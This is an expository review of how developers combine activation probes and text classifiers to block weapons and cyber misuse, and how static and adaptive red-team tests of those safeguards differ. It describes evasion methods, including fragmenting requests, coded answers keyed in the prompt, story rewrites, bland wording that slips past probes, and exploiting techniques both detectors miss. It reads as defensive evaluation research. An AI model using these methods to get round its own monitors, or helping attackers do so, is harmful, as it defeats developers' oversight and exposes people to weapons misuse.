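# Adaptive red-team evaluation of language-model safeguards that combine activation probes and text classifiers

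## The safeguards under test and how they are joined

In adaptive red-team evaluation, skilled attackers try to defeat a safeguard and change their methods as they learn how it responds. Developers of large language models use it to test the detectors that are meant to keep people from getting dangerous help from a model, chiefly with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some developers now run two kinds of detector at once. An activation probe is a small classifier, often linear, that classifies a language model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes to produce each word) as it processes or writes text. A text classifier is a separate model that scores the prompt, the response or both for harm.

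A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Refusal training has improved but still fails against some jailbreaks. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

Developers also keep training the model itself, but a separate detector is easier to repair. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that building the protection into the model risks side effects on its other work and makes later patches harder. In a June 2026 case that supports their point, Amazon researchers had found a way around the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by training a new classifier and leaving the model unchanged. The work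 took about two weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier blocks that one technique more than 99% of the time.

### Text classifiers

Anthropic calls its text classifiers Constitutional Classifiers. The company writes a "constitution" of plain-language rules on what the model may help with (college chemistry homework) and what it may not (making the most tightly controlled chemicals). A language model then generates example conversations from those rules, and Anthropic trains the classifier on them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation required 23.7% more computing and led to a 0.38% rise in refusals of harmless queries. The extra computing is high because a text classifier is itself a language model and has to process the whole conversation again. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building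 Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, note that a monitor as capable as the model it guards could double the cost of serving.

The first generation used separate classifiers for the prompt and the response. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could exploit this separation. They could get a harmful request past the prompt classifier by scattering it in pieces through a long, innocent-looking prompt. A response in coded language could also pass the response classifier, because the key to the code was in the prompt, which that classifier did not see.

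Their remedy was the exchange classifier, a text classifier that judges the response together with the prompt that produced it. It scores the prompt first, then keeps scoring as the model writes, a small batch of tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. Red-teamers found it harder to beat, but it used 50% more compute than the two older classifiers together because a larger model now had to check the output.

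### Activation probes

A probe avoids most of that bill by using numbers that the guarded model has already computed. At each token *t*, the probe of Cunningham and colleagues calculates

$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at that token, taken from one layer of the model or, in the best version, from all layers joined into one list. $W$ holds one learned weight per activation, and $b$ is a learned constant. The sum inside the brackets, called the logit, can be any number. $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1, which is used as the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful.

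A single token can get a high score by accident, so the probe's scores need smoothing. During training, the team averages the logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens. In live use, they use an exponential moving average, which mixes each new score with the running average in fixed proportions and requires storing only one number. If the mix is half and half, as in earlier work by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, one stray score of 1 among zeros raises the average to 0.5, and it falls to 0.25 at the next token. Three such scores in a row raise it to 0.875. Sustained evidence of harm is therefore much more likely to trigger the alarm than a single spike.

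A second difficulty in training is that the labels apply to whole exchanges, while the probe has to score every token, and most harmful exchanges open harmlessly. If a harmful and a harmless exchange share the same opening, ordinary training pushes the probe's scores for that opening towards 0.5, even though the words are harmless. Cunningham and colleagues address this by giving most of the training weight to the tokens where the probe is already most confident of harm. The probe then receives almost no penalty for giving a harmless opening a low score. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange is penalised heavily, which suits a streaming system, where one flag cuts off everything that follows.

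Running the probe takes almost no compute. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, the team counts about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many. In other comparisons, Kramár and colleagues report that a language-model monitor takes more than 10,000 times as much compute as their probes, and *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) cites a ratio of about a million.

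The two detectors also differ in who can obtain their scores. A text classifier needs only the transcript, so anyone who has the classifier can run it at any later time. A probe needs the model's activations, which only the company serving the model has if the model is commercial. Each probe works with only one model, because its weights fit that model's activations. Users of a commercial service don't see a score. They see only that the answer stops or a notice appears.

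Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can steer what a model writes more easily than what happens inside it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that probes might hold up worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because a probe sits inside the model the attacker is manipulating. Neither argument is decisive without tests using attacks aimed at the probe.

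### Parallel, cascade and ensemble

The simplest way to join two detectors is to run them in parallel, each with its own threshold, so that either can block an exchange. Anthropic's first-generation prompt and response classifiers worked this way. An attacker has to stay under both thresholds, but the developer has to run both detectors on all traffic. The false alarms also add up, so two detectors that each block 0.1% of harmless exchanges can together block up to 0.2%.

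In a cascade, a cheap first detector decides which exchanges a costlier second detector examines. An alarm at the first stage only sends the exchange on for a closer look, so the developer can set the first threshold low without annoying users. The average cost per exchange is

$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the costs of the two stages and $f$ is the share of traffic that goes on to the second. Anthropic's first cascade used two exchange classifiers, the first about a third as expensive as the second, and sent on about 10% of traffic. Counting the second stage as 1, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, of which the first stage takes some 77%. Most of the remaining saving therefore lay in a cheaper first stage. The weakness of a cascade is that the second detector never examines what the first one lets through, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that an attacker might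 need only to satisfy the weaker of the two.

An ensemble combines the scores of several detectors into one decision. In the weighted form, the system computes $z = \alpha z_1 + (1-\alpha) z_2$ from two detectors' logits and compares it with a single threshold. Combining detectors helps most when they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues checked for this on stored red-team exchanges and found that a probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with the small text classifier worked better than using either alone, and near-equal weights worked best. The team chose the weights on the same data they used for the test, so the measured gain is probably slightly too high.

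The system that Anthropic described in January 2026 is both a cascade and an ensemble. A linear probe scores every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes. When the score passes a threshold, an exchange classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the decision rests on

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

In an invented example, the final threshold is 0, the probe's logit is +2 and the classifier's is −3. The combined score is 0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 3 = −0.25, which is below the threshold, so the answer continues even though the probe alone would have stopped it. This affects what counts as getting past the system.

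Anthropic measured the system's compute use in a shadow deployment, in which a system scores live traffic without acting on its verdicts, from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal. Because the first stage uses almost no compute, the average in the cost formula falls from 0.43 to about 0.055, which matches the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report against the earlier cascade. The reduction is about 40-fold against the single exchange classifier. Anthropic puts the added compute on Claude Opus 4 traffic at roughly 1%.

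| System | Detectors | Compute (last generation = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Prompt classifier and response classifier | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | One exchange classifier on all traffic | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | Probe on all traffic, then probe and exchange classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

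The production system uses by far the least compute of the four, but two of the others refuse fewer queries. In its announcement, Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals from the original 2025 system's rate of 0.38%. Compared with the last-generation system in the table, the drop is about a third. Anthropic also presents 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the figure in the paper includes all refused queries, even any that should have been refused.

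### Gemini and the later systems of 2026

Google has put misuse probes into the public versions of Gemini. The study behind them, by Kramár and colleagues, covers only cyber misuse, and its probes check the user's input, not the model's answer. Long prompts gave the team the most trouble. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, and a probe that averages its score over all of them misses a short harmful passage because the other tokens dilute its score. Training on long prompts helped but cost 22 times as much. The team chose a probe trained on short prompts. It averages scores within ten-token windows and outputs the highest average.

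The same team also tested a cascade with two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. Prompts in between go to a prompted classifier, a general language model instructed to judge the prompt but not specially trained to do so. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer weighted errors than either detector alone, though the error bars are wide. The team also reports a cascade that beats Flash alone at around one-fiftieth of its cost. Unlike Anthropic's rule, this cascade can block a prompt on a high probe score alone.

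Later systems have kept the basic plan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, published in June, describes a probe that runs on all traffic and a trained classifier that decides together with it, now for cyber misuse as well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, describes the same two stages but says the probe escalates "cyber related" traffic rather than "suspicious" traffic. If the new wording reflects a real change, the first stage has moved closer to a topic filter, which is what OpenAI's earlier two-tier systems began with. A more visible change is that, on most interfaces, a flagged request to Fable 5 or 5.1 now goes to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of being refused.

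OpenAI added activation probes, which it calls activation classifiers, in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), they can stop an unsafe answer during generation on two of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. The company also scans certain conversations in real time and looks for unsafe patterns across many of them. The security vendor NeuralTrust, summarising the card, writes that an alarm pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to resume, which would make this a cascade too. OpenAI built on the same layer for GPT-6 Astra in September.

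### Refusal-rate calibration

Each of these detectors produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which it blocks. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also stops more harmless work. A catch rate cannot show how good a detector is without a false-alarm rate, because a detector that flags everything catches every attack. One of the probes that Kramár and colleagues tried missed only 0.8% of known jailbreaks but flagged 44% of long harmless prompts.

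Refusal-rate calibration sets the threshold so that the detector blocks a stated share of ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues mostly used 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. When several detectors are set to the same rate, they can be compared fairly by how many attacks each one misses. Google's team instead chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security question that resembles an attack 2. The weights reflect how rare attacks are, and another developer could reasonably choose others.

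A calibrated refusal rate holds only for the traffic on which the developer measured it. Anthropic set both its last-generation system and its exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but on production traffic they refused 0.073% and 0.038%, respectively. The rate can differ much more on specialist traffic. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that when the firm Vals AI tested Fable 5, counting the safeguard's interventions as failures lowered the model's overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but lowered its score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's statement that more than 95% of Fable sessions involve no switch to the other model, but a share of sessions cannot be compared directly with a share of single queries.

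Developers also move the threshold on purpose. For Fable 5, Anthropic widened what it calls the safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway so that fewer harmful ones slip through. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and acknowledges that they can get in the way of harmless users. The increase could come from better detectors, lower thresholds or both. Retraining can improve the trade-off between catching harmful requests and allowing harmless ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company launched the model with a deliberately broad biology classifier, then rewrote the classifier's constitution to exempt harmless uses in detail and retrained it. The revision took several weeks, and a catch rate measured at launch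 applies to the classifier it replaced.

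## Static tests and adaptive tests

A static test runs a safeguard against a fixed set of attacks collected without reference to that safeguard. An adaptive test uses adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs or adjusts in response to the safeguard under test. Either test can produce an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests (or of attempts) for which an attack succeeds. A static rate of 2% means that 2% of a known collection gets through, but it gives little idea of what happens when a blocked attacker thinks about the refusal and tries something else.

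A stricter definition comes from research on image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence. The attacker is limited only by the threat model, which is the stated set of assumptions about what an attacker can know and do.

The same paper recommends counting the best attack on each input, not the best attack overall. Let $f$ equal 1 when the safeguard holds and 0 when it fails, and suppose testers try every method $a$ in a set $A$ on every input $x$. The figure to report is

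$$\operatorname{mean}_x \, \min_{a \in A} f(a(x)) \quad \text{instead of} \quad \min_{a \in A} \, \operatorname{mean}_x f(a(x))$$

Suppose two attack methods beat a safeguard on opposite halves of all requests. The safeguard holds on 50% of requests against either method alone, but an attacker who can try both methods on each request will always beat it.

### Borderline cases

A test can use new attacks and still be static. Suppose a developer pays people to write 500 new jailbreaks without showing them the safeguard or letting them try it. The developer can't have trained its classifier on these attacks, which removes one common source of inflated results. But the test is static because the writers couldn't adapt their attacks to the safeguard.

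A generic optimiser run unchanged is harder to classify as static or adaptive. The best-known example is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm that changes a prompt token by token to make a model more likely to comply. GCG keeps the changes that raise its score, so it adapts to whatever the score measures. If the score measures only how likely the guarded model is to comply, a separate detector has no influence on the search, and the optimiser may settle on a prompt that the detector catches. Such a run counts as adaptive only if the score includes the safeguard's response, and even then nobody has considered how that safeguard works.

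*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that withstanding fixed attack sets or generic optimisers with small computing budgets is not evidence that a defence is robust. One of its results suggests how much attackers can gain from knowing a defence's design. The researchers attacked MELON, a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, a search that used no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time. With full details of the defence, it succeeded 95% of the time.

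A test that replays old attacks against a retrained safeguard is static, even if those attacks were adaptive when first used. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* states that once a developer modifies a defence, an adaptive attack has to take account of the new version. Anthropic's figure of more than 99% for the cyber classifier it trained in June 2026 seems to be a replay result, because it concerns the one technique that Amazon researchers had already found. The figure is good evidence that Anthropic fixed a known vulnerability, but weak evidence about how long a skilled attacker would need to find a variant.

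When testers run attacks that red-teamers aimed at one system against another, those attacks are at most transfer attacks on the new system. A transfer attack is developed on a substitute and then tried on the real target.

### Lessons from image classifiers

The distinction comes from a decade of failed defences against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. One popular defence was to add a detector for altered images. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten such detectors from seven papers and broke all of them. An attack on an image classifier works by minimising a loss, a number that falls as the attack gets closer to its goal. Carlini and Wagner chose a loss to suit each detector, so that the attack would evade the detector as well as fool the classifier. Many of the detectors failed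 even against an attacker who didn't know they were there, so a better static test would have been enough to expose those failures.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) studied three combinations of defences. Two used components chosen to complement each other, and the third joined three independent defences. An adaptive attacker beat all three with only small changes to the images. This is the closest historical parallel to combining a probe with a text classifier, and it is evidence against assuming that two imperfect detectors make a strong one.

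Researchers then began to include adaptive attacks in their own papers, but this was not enough either. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports successful attacks on 13 defences published at leading machine-learning conferences, whose developers had attempted adaptive evaluations. No single strategy would have beaten all 13, and the team concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each one needs careful tuning to its target.

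These results apply only partly to language models. An attacker can change thousands of pixels in an image by tiny amounts and compute which changes help. Text can only be changed in whole tokens, small changes in wording have unpredictable effects, and Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks on language models still unreliable. Someone seeking weapons advice also needs an answer that remains correct and usable. The image work therefore supports testing language models adaptively, but attack success rates for text have to be measured on text.

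### Text filters under adaptive attack

The broadest such test is by Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities and smaller organisations. Their paper appeared in October 2025 and then at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They took 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero, and used the attack they thought most likely to work against each. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

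Three of the defences rely on prompting. Spotlighting marks trusted text with special delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, an automated search beat Spotlighting 99% of the time and Prompt Sandwiching 95% of the time. RPO adds an optimised safety prompt, and an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning beat it 98% of the time. Three other defences retrain the guarded model on known attacks. Circuit Breakers and StruQ failed in every case tested, and the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones.

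Two more defences, MELON and Data Sentinel, depend on a secret that the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel hides a key and checks whether the incoming text stops a model from repeating it. The attacker could still redirect the guarded model to a different task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. At first the attacker model made simple proposals that all scored low, and a tester who stopped then would have recorded a success for Data Sentinel. Midway through training, the attacker model found a few examples that partly worked and quickly refined them into an attack that exploited details of the defence.

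The remaining four defences are the most similar to text classifiers guarding a model. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers fine-tuned from versions of BERT, an older and much smaller language model. Model Armor is a proprietary Google product. The team tested all four on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles tasks such as email and travel bookings while reading material that may contain injected instructions.

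The static test used AgentDojo's standard attack template. In the adaptive test, a language model proposed injections, the researchers' system tried them on the filter and agent together, and the model revised the more promising ones. The search ran for up to 800 queries per scenario and had access to the filter's confidence score, which users of a commercial service would not normally see.

| Filter | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
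|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, three filters let the search attack through in at least 90% of scenarios, and PIGuard let it through in 71%. The GPT-5 Mini results show most clearly how static tests can mislead. The fixed attack never succeeded against this model, even without a filter, so a developer testing any of these filters with it could have reported a perfect score to which the filter contributed nothing. The search attack succeeded in about half to four-fifths of scenarios.

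With Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard was the strongest filter in both the static test and the search, but the static test was badly wrong about how often attacks would succeed. The agent also completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard in place, compared with 74% without a filter. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep their modest resistance if they were tuned to an acceptable false-alarm rate. Small differences in the table are weak evidence. For example, Protect AI appears to make GPT-5 Mini easier to attack, but single search runs vary a good deal, and for that filter alone the team excluded scenarios where the attack became impossible because the filter redacted the information the attacker wanted.

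The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked agents on the same benchmark. On the 29 scenarios where the competition and the search overlapped, the search succeeded in 69% and the human participants collectively in 100%. This comparison favours the participants, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of them broke it, while the search had a single run. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them reached 75%, and the search did better than the other two. The participants didn't know whether a defence was present, but adapting to what the agent did was evidently enough for them to succeed.

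A general-purpose search that uses a language model now beats most of these defences without hand-tuning, which is some evidence against the 2020 claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. It still misses attacks that people find, so a failed automated search is not a good reason to call a safeguard robust.

The tests used prompt injections against all four filters, but no requests for help with weapons. An injected instruction can look like a routine office request, because it is an attack only by virtue of who wrote it and where it appears. A classifier for weapons-related misuse is meant to detect dangerous technical content, which an attacker has to disguise without ruining the answer. Anthropic's exchange classifiers are also much larger models than the three filters based on BERT, and they evaluate the request and the answer together. The results therefore don't reliably predict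 how often an attacker would beat such a classifier, but they are good evidence that a filter can have a low attack success rate in static tests and a very high one in adaptive tests.

### Probes on stored attacks

The most favourable static evidence for probes comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who collected about 7,000 exchanges in which human red-teamers sought information related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They used only red-teamers whose exchanges had never gone into a classifier's training data. They set every detector to refuse 0.1% of WildChat and ran it over the stored exchanges. An attack counted as successful if a language-model grader found the response harmful and the detector never flagged the exchange.

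A probe that read all the layers (successive processing stages) of Claude Sonnet 4, used without a text classifier, had an attack success rate of about 1.4%. If the denominator is all 7,000 exchanges, the probe missed about 100 harmful ones. Probes that read fewer layers did worse. The full probe beat the smaller of two text classifiers and almost matched the larger one, built from Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged harmless science questions more often.

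This is an impressive result for a detector that needs almost no compute to run, but it may be slightly inflated. The team counted an alarm at any point in the answer as a successful defence, even if the model had already written something harmful, and acknowledges that this could understate the attack success rate.

The greater limitation is that these attacks are a fixed set, which the red-teamers had no chance to adjust to the probe. Some of the red-teamers probably worked hard to get past the safeguard they faced at the time, so the set is tougher than a list of jailbreaks copied from the internet. Cunningham and colleagues themselves warn that relying only on synthetic benchmarks can lead to overfitting on limited test cases, and they recommend regular human red-teaming as well.

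A fixed set let the team compare training methods, numbers of layers and mixing weights on identical attacks, which would be impossible if each version faced a new group of people with different skills. Rerunning the set also takes few resources, so developers can use it to check that an update hasn't reintroduced an old vulnerability.

### Probes under adaptive attack

Published tests that attack probes are fewer and weaker than those that attack text filters. Kramár and colleagues included one set that they call adaptive red-teaming. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote known cyber requests, once each, by placing them inside a story. A grader then checked that the guarded model's answer was at least as harmful as an unguarded Gemini's answer to the original request, so that a harmless rewrite would not count as a successful attack. The test portion contained 431 prompts.

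| Detector | Plain short attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a prompted classifier | 8.6% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as a prompted classifier | 16.0% | 10.6% | 33.9% |

The team made the known jailbreaks by applying publicly available techniques to the plain attacks. The probe caught these jailbreaks more reliably than it caught the plain attacks, perhaps because a familiar jailbreak stands out. The probe would therefore score better on a static test made only of public jailbreaks than on a test with no jailbreaks. The rewritten attacks got past the probe about 18 times as often as the known jailbreaks.

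It is debatable how adaptive this set is. The team used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly revises programs to improve them, to tune the rewriting instructions, and this raised the success rate from 20% to 26%. But each prompt in the set is a single rewrite, and the team apparently tested every detector in the comparison on the same 431 prompts. For most of those detectors, the test is closer to a new set of attacks than to an attack that adapts to the detector. An attacker who kept adjusting to one probe might do better than 42.5%.

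The team did try such an attacker first. In that version, an attacking model had up to ten turns on each request and learned after every turn whether it had got past the monitor and whether the guarded model had given a harmful answer. The researchers ran it 20 times on each of 100 requests. They then compared it with an attacker who ignores all feedback and just repeats the first turn. If $M$ of $N$ first turns succeed, the chance that at least one of $T$ independent repeats succeeds is

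$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{M}{N}\right)^{T}$$

If 4 of 20 first turns succeed for a request, the chance that at least one of ten repeats succeeds is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. Across the 100 requests, simple repetition beat the attacker with feedback at every number of turns above one. Letting the attacker also see successful and failed attempts from other runs gave it only a negligible advantage.

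Some of the success that testers attribute to adaptation may come only from extra attempts. They can check this by giving a non-adaptive attacker the same number of attempts. Without that comparison, a reader could easily have mistaken the rise in success over ten turns for learning.

*Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (Blandfort and Graham, 2025) reports a much larger effect of feedback. The target was a probe on Llama 3.3 70B that detects "high-stakes" conversations, those that could lead to serious harm or large benefits. The probe looks strong on ordinary test data, where it scores a random high-stakes conversation above a random low-stakes one about 91% of the time.

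An attacking language model wrote batches of short conversations, trying to make them high-stakes without setting off the probe. A separate language model judged whether each conversation really was high-stakes, and the attacker saw the results before writing the next batch. The attacker needed no access to the probe's internals. With GPT-5 as the attacker, the probe missed 8.0% of the conversations in the first batch and 63.6% in the second half of the run. When GPT-5 tried to provoke false alarms instead, its success rate rose from 20% to 88%.

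The result depended heavily on the attacker. With Llama 3.3 70B, missed cases rose from 12% to 42%, and with Gemma 3 27B, from 0% to 22.5%. With GPT-OSS-120B, they stayed at about 4%, so a tester who used only that model would have found little wrong with the probe. The attackers' final summaries were also useful. GPT-5's summary showed that the probe tends to miss serious matters described in a bland, administrative tone, a weakness that a developer could address with new training data.

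The two studies gave their attackers different tasks, so their results conflict less than they appear to. The attacker in the Gemini study had to evade the monitor and get a harmful answer from the guarded model. GPT-5 wrote both sides of the conversation, so it didn't need to get an answer from another model. It also applied what it learned from one example to the next, while the attacker in the Gemini study worked on one request at a time. Learning how a probe generally behaves seems easier than learning how to make one particular request succeed, though nobody has tested that explanation directly.

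The 63.6% figure is suggestive at best for misuse probes. "High-stakes" is vaguer than "helps someone build a weapon", and a bland conversation about hospital equipment that gets past a probe does no harm. Blandfort and Graham also disagreed with some of the judge's labels, including one that rated a change of address on an investment account as high-stakes. They used a threshold of 0.5, not one calibrated to a refusal rate on real traffic.

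A third study, Mitra's *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), has a useful design but no usable results. It tested a probe that reads the model's activations over the first few tokens of its answer. The study used attacks that delay the harmful content until after those tokens, and a probe-aware search that tried 21 variants of an attack and kept the one with the lowest probe score. Using both helps distinguish a probe that reads the wrong part of the answer from one that reads the right part but is easy to evade. But in November 2026, Mitra added a note that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported, which includes the figures for the probe-aware search.

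The all-layer probe of Cunningham and colleagues has the best static score, but no published test has attackers targeting it alone. The probes that have faced some adaptive attacks were built differently and were designed to detect other things. Anthropic's human red-teaming tested the probe and text classifier together, which is more relevant to deployment but cannot separate the probe's contribution from the classifier's.

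### When two detectors miss the same attack

Combining a probe with a text classifier may help because each may catch attacks that the other misses. On the stored exchanges of Cunningham and colleagues, such a pair had a lower attack success rate than a pair of text classifiers. Its two detectors also agreed less in their scores, which is consistent with this result. The team measured agreement by Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if two detectors rank the exchanges in the same order from least to most suspicious, and about 0 if their rankings are unrelated.

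The correlation is encouraging, but it measures agreement across all attacks, while security depends on the attacks that both detectors miss. In two hypothetical extremes, each detector misses the 50 attacks it scores lowest out of 1,000. In the first, both detectors miss the same 50 but otherwise order the attacks at random. The rank correlation is only about 0.14, although the second detector catches nothing that the first misses. In the second, the detectors agree on the order of the top 900 attacks, but each one's lowest 50 are the other's next 50. The correlation is above 0.99, yet no attack gets past both.

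Counting joint misses is more direct. Suppose again that a probe and a text classifier each miss 50 of 1,000 attacks, and that either one can block an exchange. If their misses were independent, the expected number of attacks that both miss would be

$$1{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.05 = 2.5$$

Suppose the tester observes 10:

| | Classifier catches | Classifier misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe catches** | 910 | 40 |
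| **Probe misses** | 40 | 10 |

If the detectors were independent, 10 or more joint misses would occur less than once in 3,000 such tests. The probe misses 5% of all the attacks but 20% of those that got past the classifier (10 of 50), so its miss rate is four times as high on the attacks where the developer needs it. The combination still lets through only 1% of attacks, compared with 5% for either detector alone, but that is four times the 0.25% expected from multiplying the two miss rates.

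Measuring the overlap corrects that mistake, and developers should do it. But the 1% is an average over the attacks in the set, weighted by how often each kind appears, and a real attacker doesn't draw attacks from the set at random. Suppose the 1,000 attacks consist of 20 techniques with 50 examples each, and all 10 joint misses come from one technique. An attacker who notices this will use only that technique, which raises the success rate from 1% to 20% per attempt without a new technique or any change to the detectors. If attempts are independent, at least one in ten attempts will succeed about 89% of the time.

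The 20% figure has the same weakness. It is the probe's miss rate on attacks that beat the classifier but were not designed to beat the probe. An attacker who already has one of the 40 attacks that only the probe catches can keep the features that get it past the classifier and vary the rest until the probe misses it too. Each success is a new attack that beats both safeguards, which the original count of 10 could not have included. A fixed set cannot show whether such attacks are rare, or so distorted that the answers they produce are worthless, because it contains only attacks that people had already thought of. He and colleagues searched for attacks that beat every defence in a combination, and found them for all three combinations of image defences they studied.

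## What the attacker knows and can reach

How well an attacker can adapt to a safeguard depends on what the attacker knows about it and what the attacker can observe or change. Knowledge covers the detectors' design, training data and thresholds, and the policy on what counts as harmful. Access covers seeing the final answer, whether a safeguard blocked the exchange, which layer blocked it, and the detectors' scores and weights. It sometimes also includes fine-tuning the guarded model, which means training it further on examples the attacker supplies. An attacker can have extensive knowledge and little access, or the reverse. For example, someone who has read everything published about a safeguard may still see only refusals from it.

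An attacker's knowledge and access can both matter a great deal. Nasr and colleagues' search beat MELON more often once it had the defense's published paper and implementation. In Blandfort and Graham's experiment, which in effect varied access, GPT-5 had a written explanation of the probe and its task from the start but rarely beat the probe until it could see the results of earlier batches.

An attacker can already learn much about these safeguards from public sources. Cunningham and colleagues published the structure of Anthropic's probe-and-classifier system, its training method and how much each score counts in the final decision. They did not publish the probe's learned weights or the score at which it escalates an exchange. After Claude Fable 5 returned to service, Anthropic also published a detailed list of what the model's cyber classifiers should and should not block. The list covers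 prohibited uses, high-risk and low-risk "dual uses" that help both attackers and defenders, and benign uses. Security professionals and attackers can both use it to learn what to expect from the classifiers.

A published refusal rate, such as 0.1% of WildChat, shows an attacker how strict a detector is on ordinary conversations. Knowing the exact threshold would add little unless the attacker can also see the detector's scores and compare them with it.

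### Two ways to describe access

Nasr and colleagues define three levels of access to a target:

- **White-box.** The attacker has the model's architecture and weights, can watch its internal states, and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter any value inside the model.
- **Black-box with scores.** The attacker can send any input and receives the probabilities behind the output.
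- **Black-box, generation only.** The attacker receives only the text, or a bare label without a confidence score.

At every level they assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how much computation it takes to break.

These levels suit a single model better than a service with several parts, so *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) describes access to a layered defence along two axes. The first, separability, is how far the attacker can query each component on its own, and the second, opacity, is how much a component reveals when queried.

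With separable access, the attacker can run the guarded model and each detector individually. An attacker may have this access to a similar system and transfer what works there to the target. Anyone who had it to the target itself could run the model unguarded and would have no need to beat its detectors. With semi-separable access, every query passes through the whole pipeline, and the attacker can tell which component stopped it. For example, a classifier's refusal may always use the same sentence or arrive sooner than the model's own. With inseparable access, the attacker learns only what the system as a whole did. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that developers can easily limit attackers to this, given how often attackers have extracted secrets from side channels such as the time a computer takes to respond.

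On the opacity axis, a black-box classifier returns only "accept" or "reject", while a white-box one also reveals scores and gradients. Nasr and colleagues use these labels differently, and would call the "white-box" part of the STACK experiments black-box because it used scores but no gradients. A reader therefore can't tell from the word "black-box" alone whether the attackers saw confidence scores.

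### Access tiers for a probe and a text classifier

Applied to a probe and an exchange classifier that guard the same model, the two schemes give roughly the following tiers.

| Tier | What the tester sees of the probe | What the tester sees of the text classifier |
|---|---|---|
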